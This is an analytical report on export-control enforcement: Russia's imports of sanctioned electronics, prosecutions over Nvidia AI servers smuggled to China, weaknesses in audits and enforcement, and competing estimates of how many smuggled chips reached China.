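The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed a shared list of "common high priority items", which now has 50 product categories in six tiers. Integrated circuits are in the first tier because Russia cannot make enough of its own and few others can supply them. The list gives companies and customs officers specific goods to look for. But by 2023 Russia's imports of listed goods were within 10% of their pre-war level, while imports of a broader set of components useful to arms makers were still down 29%. Military demand for the listed goods probably outweighed the effect of the extra scrutiny.

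Governments have also imposed sanctions on intermediaries. Ribakova supports this but expects networks to adjust, so the benefit would come from higher costs. The sanctions lists have been inconsistent, and some of the largest Russian buyers in 2023 were under US sanctions but not EU or British ones.

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the missing trade in those goods then declined somewhat compared with other goods. Europe's extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours also shrank during 2023 but remained large.

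The other measure was pressure on banks. In December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's monthly sales to Russia of one tier of goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association with a veiled threat. By September sales were down to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall to the threat of sanctions and, to a lesser extent, to efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade.

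Elsewhere the effect was less clear. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, but China remained Russia's main supplier, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in its markup. The EBRD economists, however, found that evasion was much less common for products that usually depend on trade finance, the bank credit and guarantees behind international sales. In the economic model that Funke and Wende (2025) use in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, targeted sanctions on third-country firms reduce Russia's imports of critical technology.

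In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed lawsuits in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their products out of Russian weapons. The published trade data end at about that time, so they cannot show whether the lawsuits had any effect.

### Weapon electronics and AI clusters on the five features

| Feature | Electronics for Russian weapons | Cluster of 10,000 advanced AI chips |
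|---|---|---|
| Free to copy? | No | No |
| Sellers | Many makers and a worldwide resale market | Nvidia and a few rivals, through a limited number of server makers |
| Units needed | Around 100 foreign parts for one drone | About 1,250 servers |
| Support after sale | None | Repairs, software updates, specialised networking and cooling |
| Who could notice | Distributors and banks | Server makers, data-centre owners, electricity suppliers |

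Libya's centrifuge project also needed many parts, but it depended on secrecy, and one seizure helped to end it. Russia had no secret to protect and could replace a lost shipment by ordering from another trader, so enforcement raised the price of parts without exposing the buyer.

A large AI cluster is easier to monitor than the supply of chips for weapons. At the $50,000 a chip that one smuggler charged, 10,000 chips cost $500 million, as much as about 45,000 average transactions in Russia's trade in listed goods. The chips also have to work together, usually in one building with a large electricity supply. A drone factory can use microcontrollers from dozens of traders, but the newest AI chips have no comparable resale market.

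But the high price also helps smugglers. A server with eight of these chips is worth $400,000, about as much as 36 of those average transactions, so a broker can afford to invent a customer, rent a warehouse and pay for false paperwork to move a single pallet.

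## How Nvidia servers were smuggled into China

Since February 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged more than two dozen people over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips and servers, mostly to China. Those who have pleaded guilty include Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman. Most of the other accounts are still allegations.

### The Super Micro orders

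Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without a licence. Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".

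Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS widened its chip limits. They allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its premises in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records naming the buyer as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

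The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, though it is often given as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a value on only one diversion, of at least $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the payments passed through New York banks, which helps explain why a sale arranged in Asia led to a case in a Manhattan court.

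The buyer was supposed to be storing Super Micro's servers in warehouses. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas there after the real servers had left. Super Micro's compliance team inspected the stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Some of the dummy servers were displayed again that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but have not announced the result. They brought charges three months after the inspection.

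### How the three defendants have responded

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that a court released him on bail after his arrest. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and is still at large. He has not entered a plea, and Reuters could not reach his lawyer in October 2026.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted four counts: conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. Early reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, left it unclear whether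 he had promised to cooperate. EconoTimes has since reported that his plea agreement, which it dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing in September 2027.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not settle the case against Liaw. American prosecutors generally cannot use one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. They can call Sun as a witness, and Liaw's lawyers can then argue that Sun is testifying hoping for a shorter sentence.

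Super Micro is not a defendant and says the case has not affected its business, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men.

### Why the audits missed it

The auditors checked whether the warehouse held the right number of boxes with the right labels, and the replicas passed. Toshiba Machine's milling machines got past Japanese customs in much the same way.

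Testing a few servers would have been more useful than counting all of them. If a share f of the stock is fake and an auditor tests n servers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If every server is fake, testing one is enough to find a fake. If half are fake, testing five at random will find at least one 97% of the time, and if a tenth are fake, testing 22 will do so 90% of the time. Setting up a server in a warehouse takes time and a suitable power supply, but testing five is less work than checking 2,107 labels. Someone could also move a genuine server the day after the audit, so a test shows only where it was during the audit.

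The count may also have been too low to account for the sales. At $400,000 a server, the smuggler's price in the previous section, 2,107 servers would be worth about $840 million, a third of what the buyer had ordered over two years. At ordinary prices, they would be worth even less. The other servers may have been in other warehouses, but an auditor with the sales ledger could have asked where they were.

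One of the people accused of deceiving the auditors was a director of the company that employed them. Liaw and Chang could have learned what the compliance team wanted to see, and an auditor might hesitate to doubt a customer the co-founder had brought in. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If that is true, the audit was not independent even by its own standards.

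### Front companies in Texas and Florida

In the other American cases, most of the accused were brokers and small resellers who bought chips inside the United States. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so the seller had no reason to contact BIS.

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and labelled them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

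The plea became public that December, when the government announced the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, and charged two more men. Tom Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly used straw buyers to obtain Nvidia chips, which his workers then relabelled with the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan, who ran the American branch of a Chinese IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After the authorities detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

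In Florida, Janford Realtor, a Tampa property company that had never sold any property, allegedly served as a front. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, including the company's two owners, Mathew Ho and Tony Li. Brian Raymond, who had an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older model than the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and the other containing 50 H200 chips.

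### Goods declared for Malaysia and Singapore

Before November 2026, BIS had no general licence requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia or Singapore, so an exporter who named a buyer there could ship them openly.

Prosecutors in Los Angeles allege that ALX Solutions, a company founded shortly after the chip rules began, did this at least 21 times. Its customers on paper were freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The Justice Department says that none of them paid ALX, and that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024.

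The newest American case is larger. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, over more than $300 million of servers. He is charged with smuggling, conspiring to break export controls and conspiring to launder money, and prosecutors say he used false paperwork. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. According to the indictment, as reported in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, and in one deal Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each.

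Singapore has brought charges over 917 servers that companies there allegedly bought from Aperia, a local group, in 41 transactions. The authorities had received an anonymous tip that servers were going from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. A separate buyer, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that police have frozen about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million).

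In November 2026 Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. He was a director of one of the two companies that bought the 917 servers and chief operating officer of the other. Police say he had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The companies bought the servers between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

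Singapore's prosecutors have to prove that the executives lied to the suppliers, but not where the servers went or that anyone broke US export rules. Such a charge could be useful in other transit countries that do not enforce US controls, if suppliers ask for a written statement of the end user.

Some of the 917 servers allegedly passed through Malaysia, but Malaysia did not bring the charges over them. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia has opened an investigation into hardware imported by a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

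On 24 August 2026, Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

### Two Thai orders that failed

In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, over an alleged attempt to buy servers through Thailand. The case provides the most detailed account of a seller's checks working.

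In October 2023 English allegedly used the name of a Thai buyer to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million in advance. The seller then scheduled a compliance review. When English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails, the seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list.

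In February, the chip manufacturer could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April, English allegedly tried again with another Thai company and an order for 500 servers, which also failed.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* includes text messages in which Kelly worried that a genuine reseller would have a good website and published earnings. When Kelly drafted a message looking for partners to pass goods to China, Zheng told him to remove the country's name, adding, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence".

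The seller stopped the first order with an email and a few obvious questions. But the alleged conspirators were free to try another Thai company two months later. Prosecutors didn't charge them until 2026, more than two years after the first order failed. Nothing in the Justice Department's account indicates that anyone warned other server makers in the meantime.

### What is admitted and what is alleged

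| Case | Scale | Admitted | Alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Sun's part | Liaw's and Chang's parts |
| Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu's and Hao Global's part | Gong's and Yuan's parts |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 chips exported, two shipments stopped | – | Charges against four people |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | At least 21 shipments | – | Charges against two people |
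| Thai orders | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | – | Charges against three people |
| EarthMade, California | More than $300 million | – | Charges against Lui |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 to China | – | Charges against nine people |
| Singapore | 917 servers | – | Charges against five people and six companies |

The scales are not comparable and cannot be added up to estimate smuggling, because some cover goods that reached China and others cover goods that a company bought or tried to buy.

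A jury may also not hear all the evidence described in court papers. EconoTimes, in its review of five American cases, reports that one judge has excluded key evidence, but does not name the case. Judges usually exclude evidence because of how investigators obtained it or because the rules of evidence don't allow it, so such a ruling would not show that the alleged exports never happened, though it could make them impossible to prove.

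### Four elements in common

Most of these schemes began with a lawful sale. The manufacturer sold to a company in the United States, or in a country where the sale needed no licence, and the breach came when somebody later sent the goods on. The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by requiring licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but it does not cover sales inside the United States.

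Nearly all of these smuggling cases involved a false end user, which was easy to invent. Janford needed only a company registration. The US attorney in Houston said Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". These businesses could place large orders because sellers relied mainly on the buyer's own statement.

Shipping through a third country separated the exporter from China in the records and let the goods change hands beyond the reach of American officers. It was not essential, however. Gong's group allegedly sent some shipments directly to Hong Kong or the mainland by misdescribing the goods.

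Not every case has a known insider who helped. Super Micro's co-founder is the clearest example, if the charges are true. Raymond, a supplier, allegedly played a similar part in the Florida scheme, and Taiwan's case reportedly involves Nvidia staff. Singapore has not accused anyone at Dell, Super Micro or Asus of helping Aperia, and Hsu's admitted exports show that a broker could attempt $160 million of sales using only false papers. But the Thai orders, in which no employee of the seller is accused, failed at the seller's first serious review, while the alleged scheme with a director inside the company was more than ten times as large. An insider may matter more for keeping a customer's orders flowing for two years than for getting one order through.

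All of this evidence comes from schemes that the authorities found. A broker who had better paperwork, or who left his Chinese partner off the emails, might not appear in any court record.

### How investigators found out

Prosecutors have not disclosed what first made them suspect the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case. In the other cases, some of the evidence came from people and some from financial transactions.

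An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the tip had not come from any country, so it probably came from someone in the trade. The seller's questions stopped the first Thai order, and much of the evidence of the defendants' intent came from their own messages. Officers intercepted goods in Houston and Tampa.

Payments often revealed the smuggling more clearly than shipping papers did. ALX's declared customers had never paid it. EarthMade's money came from shipping companies, which normally move servers rather than buy them. Wire transfers from China funded Hsu's exports and, allegedly, $3.89 million of the Florida group's. A smuggler can print any destination on a box, but the real buyer still has to pay, and each company added between buyer and seller takes time to set up and may take a share. Banks are therefore well placed to notice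 smuggling, as they were in Russia's trade, if someone tells them which goods to look for.

### What BIS can check

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025, which had to cover licensing as well as enforcement. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent thirteen times as much on servers. Dennis also contrasts the bureau's budget with the sums in the smuggling cases.

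BIS stations export control officers at American embassies and consulates, and it sends agents from the United States on short trips. In 2025 it had one officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to CNAS. On an end-use check, the officer compares the goods with the export records and questions the buyer. The officer usually needs the host government's cooperation and often has to arrange the visit in advance, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The stickers in the Super Micro warehouse, for example, were allegedly moved the night before the visit.

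More visits would help only if officers examined the machines. At the Super Micro warehouse, one officer who chose five servers and had them opened or switched on would have learned more than ten who read the labels. Most buyers of AI servers can prove their honesty more simply, by showing that the servers are in a data centre and drawing a great deal of electricity. Hundreds of expensive machines still in their boxes months after delivery are suspicious.

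Breaking the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and Yuan also faces a fine of up to $1 million. In Singapore, Shi faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000 on each charge. A $1 million fine is about 0.6% of the $160 million in Hsu's case. A company such as Hao Global can be fined twice the gross gain, but a shell company cannot pay that, so prison is the main deterrent for small brokers.

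Seizures may matter more. Officers seized $50 million in Operation Gatekeeper. If all of that had been goods from Hsu's trade, officers would have stopped about 31% of the trade by value, just under the 33% at which the broker in the earlier calculation breaks even when he loses only the goods. The true share was probably lower, because the seizures included cash and may have included other people's chips. Hsu's trade may therefore have been profitable until his arrest, even though the government presents the case as a success.

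Prosecution is also slow compared with the useful life of a chip. Lui allegedly exported the servers in 2023 and 2024 and was arrested in October 2026. By then a Chinese owner could have used them for two years.

### Paying informers

A smuggling scheme on this scale needs many people. In the Super Micro case they allegedly included brokers, the buyer's executives and a logistics firm, and somebody had to make thousands of replicas. If k people know about a scheme and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 15 people and a 2% chance each, that is 26%. With a 5% chance each, it is 54%, well above the break-even points for most of the examples in the broker's calculation.

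In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to raise that chance. The bill would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that BIS collects from their tips, and protect them from retaliation by employers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already pays similar rewards.

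The size of the reward would depend on whom the informer exposed. A reward of 10% to 30% of the $95 million that BIS fined Cadence would have been between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. A warehouse worker who reported a shell company would get nothing, because nobody could collect the fine. Paying informers part of the value of seized goods would suit smuggling cases better, since 10% of the Gatekeeper seizures comes to about $5 million.

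Many of the people who know most about the smuggling live in Malaysia, Taiwan or China, where American law cannot protect their jobs or their safety. A large enough reward might persuade some of them to take the risk of reporting it. It might also attract people who want to be paid for exposing a crime they helped commit, or companies with false stories about their rivals. BIS would have to sort these tips with staff who already struggle to follow up on its end-use checks.

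## How many smuggled AI chips reached China, and how much it mattered

AI chips have been smuggled to China, but the number is still uncertain. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, used to say that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told lawmakers that smuggling was "a fact", according to Quartz. Alan Hsu's guilty plea has since settled that dispute in Kessler's favour. Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from those bought outside China that then disappear, and from those on sale inside China.

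### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks the growth of AI, combines both kinds of evidence.

The diversion method starts from twelve sets of allegations that Epoch collected from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips. Many were B200s, which are roughly 2.5 times as fast as H100s, so the total comes to 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro orders (141,000) and the chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed (111,000) make up nine-tenths of that. Epoch discounts the doubtful cases, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

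The resale method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can contact them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Towards the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

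Epoch runs a simulation thousands of times, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, and records the spread of totals. The median through 2025 was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the diversion method and 700,000 for the resale method. The combined median was 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

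The two methods agree fairly well, but they share some evidence, since five of the cases appear on both lists. Epoch also acknowledges that averaging the two sets of results narrows the interval, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

### How the detection rate changes the total

If all of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled reached China, the total smuggled there would depend only on the share of smuggling that had been detected.

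| Share detected | Total if all allegations are true | Total after discounting doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The last column follows Epoch's discounts. Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro orders, because prosecutors have put a value on only part of that diversion, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It then reduces everything by about a fifth to allow for errors in the reporting. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that 25% of smuggled chips are detected, the total is 610,000, close to Epoch's median for this method.

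These discounts matter because Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Without Megaspeed, the same calculation gives about 430,000. The Super Micro allegation looks stronger. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

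Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch's figures are educated guesses. Its central figure of 25% draws on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. Epoch expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. It gives the upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

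### Why the other counts differ

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small purchases by shell companies and larger ones by front companies posing as cloud providers. As a rough check, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Dealers may have exaggerated their stock, or several may have advertised the same goods.

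ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025, bringing the total to 452,000, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment, which raised it by 30%.

Much of the gap between these estimates and Epoch's comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. ChinaTalk treats each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as equal to an H100. But CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, and CNAS's estimate comes to about 103,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion. Epoch's figure for 2024 is 159,000. Its figure for 2025 is 480,000, because it assumes that about half the chips were B200s or the newer B300s.

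The similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because two of them draw partly on the third. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale method uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could document. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the prices in the smuggling cases, $13.4 million would buy a few hundred chips. C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

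C4ADS could count only chips that the records named, so a server labelled as tea would not appear. Buyers can also hide chips in larger contracts. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, many of the universities' chips were part of large orders for many products. C4ADS's total is therefore a minimum and a poor guide to the scale of the trade, but the records show that state institutions sometimes bought restricted chips under contracts that outsiders could read.

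Customs records provide a way to estimate smuggling without relying on sellers or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same server trade, a method economists also used to study Kyrgyzstan's missing imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. At Epoch's value per chip for Super Micro, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That figure may include some ordinary servers, and it leaves out chips that reached China by other routes.

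### Estimates for 2026

The published figures for 2026 are higher and harder to check. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in that year's public statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The paper therefore relies on price. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI servers.

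At the same value per chip as before, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents in one year, nearly as many as Epoch's median estimate for all the years to 2025. But an average price is not enough to identify what was in each box, and the customs category also covers ordinary servers.

The same firm says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. If 141,000 H100-equivalents need a little over 100 megawatts, as in the Super Micro case, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders cannot easily check the 1.5-gigawatt figure because it comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

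Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also cites a press report alleging that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $7.5 billion of shipments, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch's list covers. The allegation comes from two people who know the executive, and Epoch may have already counted some of the chips. If the allegation is true and Epoch had not counted most of them, Epoch's median is probably too low.

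### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch reports that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the list price. Individual deals vary more widely. One seller reportedly got $103 million for about $50 million of hardware, while another got $230 million for $180 million of hardware, a markup of 28%.

The low end of that range, 50%, is the markup in the earlier example of a broker's break-even point. At a 100% markup, the authorities must stop 33% of shipments, up from 20%, for the broker to only break even. If the broker loses only the goods, the share rises from 33% to 50%.

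Known seizures are far below those levels. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together with the $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper, that is about 2% of the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records. Officials may have made seizures they did not announce, but the total would have to be about ten times as large to reach even the lowest of those break-even points.

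Investigators usually uncover a smuggling scheme after the chips have arrived and the buyer has paid. The broker then risks prison, but the buyer keeps the chips, so Epoch's 25% detection rate is not the chance of losing a shipment.

At these marked-up prices, Chinese buyers get between 5,000 and 6,700 chips for money that would buy 10,000 at list price. That is a serious handicap, although smaller than a ban is supposed to impose. The handicap may have been smaller still in some periods, since CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Demand grew after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found that dealers sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips in China in three months.

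### How much computing power smuggling added

ChinaTalk also counted the computing power that China got by other means. Its medians, in H100-equivalents, are:

- 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
- 452,000 smuggled
- 904,000 made in China
- 1,026,000 rented from data centres abroad

China's total is about 2.8 million, against some 20 million worldwide, so the rest of the world had about six times as much as China. If the smuggled chips had stayed outside China, the ratio would have been about 7.4. With Epoch's upper estimate of 1.6 million smuggled, the ratio would be about 4. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling narrowed the gap but mattered less than renting, which was generally legal before November 2026.

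Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out some things that affect how useful smuggled chips are. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair smuggled chips in a large cluster, and it is unclear how well other engineers can. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips in one place, and 1,000 chips spread among several universities cannot do the same work. On the other hand, smugglers brought in the B200, which China could not buy legally.

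At least one leading developer may have used smuggled chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. These traces do not prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented the chips abroad.

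### Do leaky controls still hold China back?

The best evidence that the controls work is the distribution of computing power. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, including chips made in China (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). But China had about 18% of the chips by number (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect if a control on powerful chips leaked but still worked.

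Chinese developers have described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge partly to having used less computing power in training. Developers benefit from appearing to achieve their results with few resources, but DeepSeek's admission of a weakness in its own product is more convincing than a general complaint.

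One argument against the controls is that Chinese models are good anyway. Patel and colleagues write that many American startups rely on Chinese open models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to trail their competitors by up to nine months, partly because of export controls. That is a short delay, given that the controls left China with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. A delay of several months could still matter if AI is improving quickly, but it could matter little if Chinese models are good enough for most uses, including military ones.

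Some of China's success also came from chips acquired before the controls. DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, a few months before the first chip rules (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). These stocks become less useful as newer models need more computing power, so the controls may have only recently begun to matter more.

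Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and weaken American influence. They are partly right, since Chinese firms that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from someone else. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones. It also expects Beijing to favour Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Sales have been slow since they resumed, which fits that expectation, although American licence conditions may also be a cause. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, almost a year after Washington agreed to allow them.

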